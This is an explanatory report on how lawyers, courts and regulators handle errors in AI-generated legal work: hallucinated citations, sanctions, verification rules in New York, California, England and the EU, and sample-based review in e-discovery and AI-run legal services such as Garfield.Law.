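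Judges' chambers have made similar mistakes. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity. Both said the drafts had gone out before the chambers' usual review. Neals replaced his spoken ban on using AI for research with a written one. Wingate required a second clerk to review every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

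Wingate's change is the more useful of the two because a ban does not ensure that drafts are reviewed, and an intern had already broken one such ban. Bans may also be hard to maintain because AI use in chambers is common. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60% reported using at least one AI tool and 30% used AI for legal research.

### Checks that missed the errors

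In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prominent law firms, filed an emergency motion for Prince Global Holdings in a New York bankruptcy court. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the motion contained fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities. The firm's two safeguards failed to catch the errors, and the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them.

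Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring group, apologised to the court in a letter dated 18 April. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* quotes the main admissions, which were that the lawyers who prepared the motion had not followed the firm's AI policies and that a separate review of legal citations, whatever their origin, also "did not identify the inaccurate citations". The firm reviewed its other filings in the case and found no further errors that it attributed to AI.

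If two checks each catch 80% of errors and fail independently, together they miss only 4%. But an emergency motion puts everyone under the same time pressure, so whatever made the drafters skip one check could have weakened the other. The letter calls the second check a failure of review, but a "review process" can mean looking up every citation or just reading for typing errors, and only the first would reliably reveal that a case does not exist.

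Lawyers may also skip a check because they trust the supplier. Demir mentions an October 2026 case, Mercante v. Tarzia, in which the author of several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. In Farris, a federal appeals case in the Sixth Circuit, counsel used CoCounsel, another Westlaw product. The court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology providers, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data.

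Vaquill AI also analysed the database's 587 entries for American lawyers, only 117 of which name a tool. About half of those mention ChatGPT, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Paying for a specialist product has therefore not removed the need to check its output. The counts don't show which tools are safer, because nobody knows how often lawyers use each one.

*AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) describes several filings with errors that a check of case citations would miss. One lawsuit alleged breaches of contract terms that were not in the contract. An opposition brief cited real cases but relied on a lawyer's declaration that did not exist. Two litigators wrote the article about their opponents' filings and inferred that AI had written them, so the cause of the errors is uncertain.

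### What the database counts

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database in 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem in court. By late November 2026 it held 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Demir reports that, of the 2,203 cases it held in October, 1,264 dated from 2026 and 933 (42%) involved someone citing a real authority for something it does not say. Other trackers are smaller. One kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

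Each entry is a court decision, whether or not the court imposed a sanction. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which nobody confirmed AI use. Most entries do not involve lawyers. By Vaquill AI's count on 12 October, people without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American cases, and lawyers for 587.

The database cannot show how well review works, because each entry is the end of a chain:

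recorded cases = filings that used AI × share with an error × share of errors that review missed × share of those that a court wrote about

Suppose lawyers file a million documents written with AI, and 10% of the drafts contain an error. If review catches 99% of the errors and courts discuss half of the rest, the database gains 500 cases. It also gains 500 if review catches only half of the errors and courts discuss 1% of the rest. The number of cases alone therefore doesn't show how well lawyers review AI output.

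A rough estimate exists only for the number of filings that used AI. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which a detector flagged text as AI-written in about 1% of complaints from 2023 and about 18% from 2026. Recorded American cases grew much faster over a similar period. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, lists 11 in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in the first seven months of 2026. Judges and opponents now look for invented cases, and Charlotin has automated part of the search, so this growth doesn't show that AI drafts got worse or that lawyers stopped checking.

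Misrepresented authority is probably undercounted more than invented authority, because exposing it requires someone to read the cited case and be willing to argue about what it says. Omissions hardly appear at all, because a brief that leaves out the controlling case may lose without the court ever learning that AI wrote it.

The number of cases has started to fall. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

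Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, about 1,630 of the cases in the November figures date from before 17 May. On that day the database listed only 1,455, so Charlotin must have added about 175 of them later. Similar additions could erase much of the gap between the second and third quarters. The fourth-quarter drop looks too large for later additions to erase, though that quarter's data are also the least complete.

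Charlotin's explanation is plausible but does not fit all the evidence. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT's default model invented more citations in late 2025 than in mid-2024. Lawyers may have moved to better tools or may be checking more. The database does not show which, because either change would mean fewer errors reach a judge.

### Whether sanctions deter

Many judges and scholars think that sanctions have not worked. In February, the Fifth Circuit wrote in Fletcher v. Experian (2026) that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite years of news stories and training. In the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Rodriguez (2026) surveys decisions under Rule 11, which makes a lawyer's signature a promise of reasonable inquiry, and finds that judges treat similar violations inconsistently and that the penalties have failed to deter. Liu and colleagues add that courts raised penalties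 after finding lighter ones insufficient.

Some lawyers repeat the mistake even after a court catches them. Wilson apologised to the Mississippi judge on 20 January 2026. In March she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes, and she admitted that she had not verified them. The Mississippi court had not yet fined her, so her case is evidence about the effect of a public hearing rather than a penalty. She was already facing sanctions, however, which gave her strong reason to be careful.

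The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which opposing counsel found six invented cases in the defendant's opening brief. The defendant's lawyer blamed formatting errors and cited more invented cases. In the reply brief, the lawyer admitted "a serious error" but cited still more, bringing the total to 23. Masnick (2026), who writes for the news site Techdirt, reports that in 2026 lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation corrected a brief containing invented citations, but the corrected version contained additional ones.

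These stories do not show how often warnings fail, because lawyers who took a warning seriously and checked everything afterwards do not make the news. The rise in cases is also weak evidence that sanctions fail to deter. AI use grew so quickly that cases could have multiplied even if sanctions had stopped most lawyers from filing unchecked work. Measuring deterrence would require comparing errors in later filings between similar lawyers who did and did not hear about a nearby sanction.

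A rough estimate suggests that fines alone are too small to give lawyers a financial reason to check citations. In the earlier example of filings with 25 citations, 22% of unchecked filings contain a bad one. By Vaquill AI's count, 158 (27%) of the 587 cases involving American lawyers carry a dollar figure, and the median is $3,000. Even if every bad filing led to a court decision, the expected fine for skipping the check would be about $180 (22% × 27% × $3,000), well below the $500 cost of the check.

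Most lawyers also fear for their licence. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases. If every bad filing led to a decision, such a sanction would have to cost the lawyer about $7,300 to make checking worthwhile, which it surely does. If only one bad filing in ten led to a decision, the sanction would have to cost about $110,000. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how often anyone notices the error, which nobody knows.

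The most severe penalties are getting harsher, but courts may be treating the typical case more leniently. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended two immigration lawyers for six months and fined them $2,500 each in LNU v. Blanche. The law firm Steptoe discusses the ruling alongside Withers. In Langham's figures, the share of American cases that brought a monetary sanction fell from 19% for 2025 cases to 9% for 2026 cases, and the share that brought a disciplinary referral fell from 11% to 3%. Part of the fall could be because some of the newer cases may still bring penalties and the mix of lawyers and unrepresented people may have changed.

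Courts also punish lawyers more heavily for hiding an error than for failing to check. The judges in both Fletcher and LNU wrote that candour might have earned the lawyers a lighter penalty, and Legalytics, a newsletter that reviewed 100 recent cases, stresses how much depends on what lawyers do once an error surfaces. Leniency for candour is a sensible way to get errors corrected quickly, but it also reduces the penalty for lawyers who skip the check and apologise if caught, so it probably deters lying more than carelessness.

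Some courts now expect opponents to do more of the checking. The ABA Journal reports that the Northern District of Mississippi and the Seventh Circuit, an appeals court in Chicago, have faulted lawyers for missing invented citations in the other side's filings. This would raise the chance that someone notices, which, based on the arithmetic, is probably worth more than a larger fine. But it makes one client pay to review the other side's work. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October 2026 a federal judge in New York shifted that cost back, ordering a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case. The lawyers who were owed the money had first tried to collect it directly and, in the judge's word, got the "runaround".

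## What professional and court rules require

Professional and court rules on human review of AI output take four forms. Some require a person to check every output of a certain kind, some ask lawyers to check in proportion to the tool and the task, some bar AI from a task altogether, and some reserve the decision itself for a person. In the United States, much of what these rules cover is still in guidance or draft form. The table shows where the main rules stood in early December 2026.

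| Rule | What it fixes | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Bar Association, Formal Opinion 512 | Checking in proportion to tool and task | Lawyers, as guidance | Issued July 2024 |
| New York Part 161, model rule | Review of every court paper prepared with AI | Lawyers and parties, if the judge adopts it | Available since 1 June 2026 |
| New York courts' interim policy | Review of all AI content; advice against general-purpose tools for legal research | Judges and court staff | In effect since October 2025 |
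| California Senate Bill 574 | A personal check of every citation in a court filing | Lawyers | Signed; applies from 1 January 2027 |
| California State Bar amendments | A check of every cited authority | Lawyers | Draft; comments open until 12 January 2027 |
| Florida Bar opinion on AI agents | No agents in depositions or negotiations | Lawyers, as guidance | Proposed |

### Checking in proportion to the tool and the task

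Formal Opinion 512 applies the American Bar Association's model conduct rules to generative AI. It doesn't bind lawyers directly, because they are governed by their own state's rules, but state bars draw on it. LawSites' *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024) quotes its central requirement, that lawyers never rely on AI output "without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". How much is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. A tool built for legal practice, or one used for a discrete task such as generating ideas, may need less checking, particularly where the lawyer's experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on its results.

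Mississippi's bar repeated that passage in its Ethics Opinion 267 and told lawyers to "trust but verify". The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) calls the passage wrong. A lawyer who has used a research product for months without seeing it invent a case could read the opinion as permission to check the next cases less carefully. But vendors change their models constantly, and the opinion describes the tools as "a rapidly moving target". It also cites the study in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

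For case research the criticism is right. A lawyer who has never seen an invented case has evidence of reliability only if they looked for one. Checking 100 outputs and finding no errors rules out only error rates above about 3%, and the court filing in the earlier table of five tasks requires 2,400 outputs checked without an error. An internal summary requires only 60, so experience can reasonably justify lighter checks on low-stakes work. Generating ideas is one example, because a bad idea does little harm and the lawyer will usually discard it. The National Law Review's proposal, verification "according to risk", is also proportionate checking, but it bases the amount of checking on the possible loss and does not reduce it because the lawyer is familiar with the tool.

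The opinion also gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. The lawyer may not need to read them all if a test on a smaller set shows that the summaries are accurate. The National Law Review objects that the example leaves out the stakes, how representative the test set is, and whether the vendor changed the tool between the test and the real job. The size of the test matters too. If a lawyer checks 60 of 1,000 contracts and finds no errors, nearly 50 of the others could still have faulty summaries. That may be acceptable for sorting contracts, but not for telling a client who is buying a company which contracts the other side can end.

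### A check on every court filing

The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) created Part 161 of the state's court rules. Its policy is that courts should neither prohibit AI in the preparation of court papers nor require people to disclose its use. Judges who still want a rule are encouraged to adopt the model in the appendix. That model requires anyone who used AI to "carefully review the paper" and check independently that it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. Under the model, signing the paper certifies that this review took place.

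In *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026), the New York State Bar Association explains that judges may adopt the model rule, write their own or add nothing. If they add nothing, an older rule still treats every signature as certifying that the filing contains no false statements of fact or frivolous arguments.

Where a judge does adopt the model, review is mandatory whatever the confidence score. But the certificate covers only fabrication. A real case cited for the wrong point is not obviously "fabricated or fictitious", and 42% of the cases in Charlotin's database in October involved that kind of error. A lawyer could satisfy the certificate by checking that each cited case exists, the task software already does best, and still mislead the court. Only lawyers' older duty of candour, which forbids them to make false statements to a court, would cover errors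 other than fabrication.

The committee that drafted the rule gives its reasons in the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025). It rejected a ban because people can use AI without knowing it and a ban would rule out valuable uses. It also wanted to prevent judges from setting different rules, as had already happened in the federal courts. It rejected a disclosure requirement because, once a lawyer has conscientiously reviewed a paper, the court gains nothing from knowing that AI helped write it. The committee did not expect people to knowingly avoid the duty.

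That last assumption looks optimistic after Withers, where four lawyers signed briefs whose citations none of them had verified. Disclosure is most useful when nobody did the review, because it tells the judge and the other side which filings to check first. But a lawyer who skips the check may well skip the disclosure too, and as AI use spreads, disclosure will do less to narrow down which filings to check. The final text also covers more than the committee proposed. The draft applied to generative AI, while the adopted definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals set by people, which arguably includes an ordinary search engine.

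Other New York rule-makers disagree about disclosure. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that since October 2025, Judge Vernon Broderick of the federal court in Manhattan has required lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI and certify an independent review. Fox Rothschild's *AI in New York Litigation* describes a state bill that would require an affidavit that a person reviewed the source material and verified the AI-generated content. The bill is better drafted than the model rule in one respect, because it mentions the source material, which a reviewer has to open to catch a misstated holding.

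California's Senate Bill 574 became law on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). From January, no paper filed in a California court may contain a citation that an attorney responsible for the paper has not "personally read and verified", in the wording quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*. The duty applies whether or not AI was used. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, cites the law firm Holland & Knight's reading that it covers every citation, including those from an associate, a paralegal, a research service or an old brief.

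If lawyers must read every cited case even in a brief they wrote by hand, the argument about the cost of reviewing AI output changes, because reading the cases is not extra work caused by using AI. It is still new work for the many litigators who, according to Slaw's critique, rely on cases they have not read.

In a large case, the cost of review is easy to justify. Using the earlier figures, reading 25 cases for $4,000 breaks even if 1% of filings contain an error. If one citation in 100 is wrong, 22% of such filings contain an error. The cost is harder to justify in a small case. Suppose a brief in a $10,000 dispute cites three cases, which cost $480 to read. Review breaks even if 6% of such briefs contain a wrong citation, but if one citation in 100 is wrong, only about 3% do. Counting only the client's money, review is not worth it. It becomes worthwhile if an error also costs the court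 and the other side about $10,000 between them, which is possible but probably high for a dispute of that size. A uniform rule spares lawyers this calculation, but it makes those with small cases spend money on checks that are probably not worth it.

The California wording leaves unclear what must be read and who must read it. The text refers to reading citations. Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s SB 574* takes this to mean reading the cited sources, which is the only way to find a misstated holding. Legislators also changed "the attorney responsible" to "an attorney responsible" late in the process, so one of several lawyers on a case can apparently do all the reading. Local counsel might therefore still sign a brief without reading it, as McClinton did in Mississippi.

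According to the California Courts Newsroom's *California lawmakers pass bill governing lawyers' use of AI* (2026), the law requires only "reasonable steps" to verify the accuracy of AI output other than citations in court filings. California therefore requires a fixed check on those citations, where the check is well defined and an error can lose the case, and proportionate checking elsewhere. This division is sensible, but it leaves limitation dates under the looser standard, even though an error there can also end a claim.

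The State Bar of California reached a similar division after first proposing a broader rule. In August 2025 the state's Supreme Court asked it to consider putting its AI guidance into the binding conduct rules. LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) describes the first draft, from March. A duty to verify every output would cover a list of possible deposition questions as fully as a brief. The second draft, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would require lawyers to exercise professional judgment over all aspects of their use of AI and to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. When citing authorities to a court, they would also have to make sure that none is misstated or taken out of context. The duty to verify would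 extend to authorities cited to clients and other parties, whom the citation clause in Senate Bill 574 does not protect.

Morris (2026), a law firm partner, supported the second draft in *Supplemental Public Comment* but still found it too broad. Morris asked the bar to replace "all aspects" with a materiality standard and to expressly adopt risk-proportionate review. The amendments are not yet in force, and the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists them for another round of comments.

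In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their professional work, including advice to clients and court papers. The court set out this duty without any new rule, in Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey and a second case heard at the same time. It compared the duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and the court held that this was no excuse. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure that lawyers comply, which makes the people who set workloads partly responsible.

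### Tasks that rules keep away from AI

The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) governs judges and court staff, not the lawyers who appear before them. It describes general-purpose AI programs as "not suitable for legal writing and legal research" because they may produce incorrect or invented citations and analysis. This applies to private systems as well as public chatbots.

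In practice the sentence is strong advice, although it reads like a ban, because it appears in an explanatory part of the policy and the mandatory part has no such prohibition. The mandatory part limits staff to approved products, requires training before they use any of them, and requires them to review everything a generative program produces. Approval means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a given task. The approved list of October 2025 includes two general-purpose tools, Microsoft's Copilot Chat and the free version of ChatGPT, but no dedicated legal research product.

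One of its narrower provisions is better targeted. Staff may use AI to summarize a long document, but someone must check the summary against the original if other court personnel will rely on it or the public will see it. This requirement depends on how the summary will be used, not on how reliable the tool seems. The check can also reveal omissions, because everything the summary should contain is in the original.

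Guidance for judges in England and Wales similarly does not recommend AI for legal research or legal analysis, but it accepts that a chatbot can usefully remind judges of material they would recognise as correct. This distinction depends on whether the user can verify the answer, which is a better basis for a rule than the type of product. New York's advice is based on the error rates of general-purpose tools, so it could become outdated as those tools improve.

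Florida may go further for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports on a proposed advisory opinion under which agents should never take depositions (the sworn questioning of witnesses before trial), negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. A question in a deposition or an offer in a negotiation takes effect as soon as the agent makes it, so a requirement that a person approve output before anyone relies on it would bar agents from doing such work live, however accurate they are.

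### What counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that legislation authorises, or that the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

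Whether the rule applies then depends on the meaning of "solely". Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 treat a decision as solely automated even if a person had a token role in it. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly defines a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in it.

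In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whom a bank then refused a loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan.

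By the same reasoning, software that scores applicants for legal aid could be making the decisions, even if a member of staff approves each one. But frequent agreement with the software doesn't prove that nobody is reviewing its output, because a careful reviewer will also agree with an accurate tool nearly all the time. Careful and careless reviewers differ in how they handle wrong outputs, so an organisation that wants to prove its review is real needs to measure the share of wrong outputs its reviewers catch. Neither the guidelines nor the judgment sets a required share.

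Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. High-risk systems include those that help courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar systems for alternative dispute resolution. The category excludes law firms' research tools and software for purely administrative work, such as anonymizing judgments. A provider can also avoid the duties by documenting that its system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The Act's preamble states that a human must make the final decision in court.

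Article 14 mentions automation bias, which is unusual in a statute, but it creates only a modest duty: providers must enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Green's survey found that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, so awareness alone will not make reviewers catch errors reliably. Article 26 is more useful because it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This partly addresses Elish's concern about reviewers who take the blame without having any control.

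Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a fixed human check for one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as a face. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The Act has no equivalent requirement for courts. Its high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this group of systems to as late as 2 December 2027.

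American rules on adjudication forbid delegating decisions to AI. New York's interim policy allows judges to use AI for assistance, but not to make the decisions they are ethically obliged to make. Under California's new law, arbitrators may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI, and they must tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record. It is hard to decide when assistance becomes delegation. A judge who reads an AI summary before the briefs still makes the decision, but the summary may already have determined which arguments seem important. A firmer rule would require the judge to read the parties' papers first.

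### Rules that assume someone knows the error rate

Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, analysed ten sets of rules, reports and training materials that guide the state's lawyers and judges. They converge on three instructions: understand the tool's limits, verify its output in proportion to the task, and review and certify before filing. Following these instructions well means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. Williams argues that to do this, a lawyer needs to know how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to notice them. These are the error probability, the loss and the catch rate in the break-even calculation.

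Nobody has measured all three for legal AI. The existing studies cover a few tools at single points in time and use methods too different to compare. Even so, training materials tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate, and a bar report tells legal aid organisations to establish their own error rates. At least one New York judge improvised reliability experiments during a case. The New York State Bar Association's committee on AI acknowledged that independent benchmarks were unavailable but still told lawyers to vet tools for reliability. The association's governing body approved a later version of that guidance, *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in October.

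Williams thinks institutions fill the gap with written policies, training, pilot projects, specialists and sign-offs. These procedures show that someone followed the steps, but not that the steps catch errors. Suppose a lawyer has often used a tool to summarise short documents and now uses it to draft arguments from long ones. Opinion 512 permits less checking where experience supports it, but the lawyer cannot tell whether that experience still applies.

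This argument is strong against proportionate checking but much weaker against a duty to check every item, because a lawyer who must open every cited case doesn't need to know how often the tool invents citations. Williams partly concedes this by describing citation checking as a defined task with adequate software to support it. When the stakes are high, not knowing the error rate is a reason for a fixed duty, since a firm that cannot show that errors are rare enough has no basis for skipping review.

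But a duty to check everything works only if lawyers can list what to check. They can list the citations, quotations and dates in a brief, but not any cases it is missing. Williams argues that the only way to find a missing case is to redo the work. The independent search suggested earlier takes less work, but it cannot guarantee that nothing is missing. Arguments are also hard to check completely, because a lawyer can always read them more closely. A lawyer with two hours to review a 30-page brief has to choose what to check most closely, and error rates for each type of mistake would help with that choice.

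Even where review is mandatory, there is still a need to measure what share of errors reviewers catch. Staff at the Los Angeles court reviewed every request for default judgment without first needing to know the error rate, but only an audit revealed that they were missing serious defects.

Williams overstates the case in two places. Williams cites Withers as an example of a policy that told lawyers to verify but not how much. The partner who wrote the city's briefs did not verify the citations at all, so a more precise policy would probably have made no difference. Williams also argues that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents because each one is unique, yet calls for failure rates by task, which require treating documents of the same kind as a sample. Liu and colleagues did this when they counted invented citations across thousands of AI-written references.

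The paper is more persuasive on who bears the burden. Where a judge adopts New York's model rule, a tenant without a lawyer must certify the same review as a large firm, but may have to do it with a free database that lacks many decisions. New York's advisory committee reports that courts seem to only warn most unrepresented people whose briefs contain invented cases, so judges already apply the duty more leniently than its wording suggests. California's citation rule avoids the problem by placing the duty on attorneys.

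## Legal services that review by stage or by sample

Lawyers in large lawsuits already discard hundreds of thousands of documents that no person has read, after checking a sample to estimate what they missed. American courts have allowed this for more than a decade. This practice is the strongest practical argument against requiring a person to check every output. Newer AI services that plan to review by sample have been slower to start doing so.

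### How a sample replaces full review

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a company may have a million emails to search. In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant. A classifier learns which words go with each label and ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant. In a version called continuous active learning, reviewers read from the top of the ranking, and the software updates it as they label more documents. They stop when few relevant documents are turning up and leave the rest unread.

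To estimate what they missed, the lawyers read a random sample of the discarded pile. Suppose they have found 18,000 relevant documents and discarded 900,000, and a sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains three relevant ones:

missed documents ≈ (3 ÷ 1,500) × 900,000 = 1,800

recall ≈ 18,000 ÷ (18,000 + 1,800) = 91%

An estimate based on only three relevant documents is imprecise. The 95% range for the number of missed documents is about 370 to 5,300, which puts recall (the share of relevant documents found) between 77% and 98%. A sample four times as large, with 12 relevant documents, would narrow the recall range to between 85% and 95%.

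At $2 a document, reading the sample of 1,500 costs $3,000, while reading the whole pile would cost $1.8 million. Even reviewers who made no mistakes would find only 1,800 more relevant documents, at $1,000 each, which few lawsuits could justify.

But recall counts every document equally, and the email that would decide the case could be among the missing 1,800. The reviewing side also saves the money, while its opponent bears the loss from a missed document, so opponents have good reason to ask for the sample results.

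Grossman and Cormack argued in 2011 that technology-assisted review could be more effective and cheaper than having people read everything. They relied on tests using 569,034 emails, with results ranging from 87% recall with 67% precision (the share of selected documents that were relevant) to 69% recall with 88% precision. In 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved the method in Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe. In 2015, in Rio Tinto v. Vale, he wrote that courts would permit it whenever the party producing the documents wanted to use it.

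### Generative AI does the sorting

Generative AI can do the same job without labelled training examples. A lawyer describes in a prompt what counts as relevant, and the model labels each document. In June 2026 Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave compared two products from the software company Relativity on 45,004 documents from litigation over opioids. An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. Measured against the expert's judgments, the generative tool reached 88% recall and the older active-learning process reached 64%.

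In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) object that the two figures measure different things. In the older process, junior lawyers read what the software selected and could reject it, whereas the generative tool's selections counted without human review. Cormack and Grossman recalculated recall, treating both tools alike.

| Tool | Recall when junior lawyers had the final say | Recall when the software had the final say |
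|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 59.5% | 88% |
| Active learning | 64% | 97% |

For both tools, human review of every selected document cut recall by about a third, because the junior lawyers rejected many documents that the expert considered relevant. They spoiled correct outputs at a far higher rate than the one in 200 in the earlier example.

The review was also useful. Active learning reached 97% only because it selected 76% of the collection, so more than 90% of its selections would have been irrelevant. Cormack and Grossman accept that courts would probably consider such a review disproportionate. They get a better result with a variant of active learning in which people label only 2,000 documents and the software sorts the rest. This variant roughly matched the generative tool, and it takes eight seconds to train and run once the documents are in numerical form.

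Cormack and Grossman developed the methods that do well in their comparison, so they have a stake in the result. They also had data from only one lawsuit. The sample contained 73 relevant documents, so the generative tool's true recall could be anywhere from 78% to 94%. Their main point, that the Redgrave study does not show generative AI to be better, is still sound because it depends on comparing like with like. Relativity would not disclose enough about its prices to show which method is cheaper on a large collection.

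A recall figure also depends on who reads the sample, because reviewers often disagree about which documents are relevant. In the study, the expert and the junior lawyers agreed on only 32% of the documents that either called relevant. In earlier studies, professional reviewers agreed on 16% to 35%, and one expert who judged the same documents twice agreed with his own earlier labels on only 60% to 81%. If the reader in the first example recognises only two-thirds of relevant documents, the three found in the sample represent four or five, and recall falls from 91% to about 87%.

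### Why privilege review is different

Lawyers often keep individual review for documents that may be privileged, because a wrong decision hurts their own client. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) simulated this choice with 5,000 artificial documents and an agent running GPT-4o. The agent classified each document ten times, and the system sent the document to a lawyer if the answers varied too much.

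| Documents a lawyer reviewed | Privileged documents wrongly cleared for release |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| 12.4% | 5.1% |
| 23.7% | 3.2% |
| 47.9% | 1.7% |
| All | 0.4% |

Sinha and colleagues say that reviewing 23.7% of the documents saves about 76% of lawyers' hours. But eight times as many privileged documents are disclosed as under full review, so they are wrong to call the risk comparable.

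Whether full review is worth the extra cost depends on how much a leak costs. Suppose 10% of documents are privileged and each review costs $2. For every 1,000 documents, moving from no review to the 23.7% threshold costs $474 and prevents about five leaks, or $93 each. Going on to full review costs another $1,526 and prevents about three more, at roughly $545 each. This extra review is close to break-even for the ordinary document in the earlier table, where a leak costs $500, and well worth its cost for a memo on trial strategy.

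These figures are a weak guide to real cases, because GPT-4o is old and real email is messier than artificial documents. The paper also gives the unreviewed agent a recall of 74%. If that refers to privileged documents, it is hard to reconcile with only 8.3% wrongly cleared.

A clawback order makes some of these mistakes reversible. Under Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a federal court can order that disclosing a privileged document in a case does not waive the privilege, in that case or elsewhere. The order can apply however careless the review was, and the other side has to return the document. This reduces the harm from a leak enough to justify sampling for most documents. But opposing counsel who has read a memo stating the client's lowest acceptable settlement can't forget the number, so the most sensitive documents still need human review.

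### Garfield.Law

Garfield.Law, an English firm that helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000, charges too little to pay for much human review. A polite reminder costs £2 and a letter threatening court action costs £7.50, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. £2 would pay for 32 seconds of a trainee solicitor's time at £225 an hour, the trainee rate in a television programme that tested Garfield.

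The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced in May 2025 that it had authorised Garfield as the first purely AI-based law firm in England and Wales. The system is not allowed to propose case law, which avoids the risk of invented citations. It needs the client's approval before taking each step. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm had to supervise claims more closely during the launch.

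Philip Young, the solicitor who founded the firm with the physicist Daniel Long, told Legal Futures that he was watching every document during the launch and planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the results.

More than a year later, he had not done so. In Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, Young said that a solicitor checked each document before it went out and that he would hire more solicitors if the volume became too much for him. Automated checks would be in addition to human oversight. *你的钱，可以讨回来了* (2026), a profile in 中国新闻周刊 (*China Newsweek*), reports that Young still reviewed every document himself in August 2026, some in seconds.

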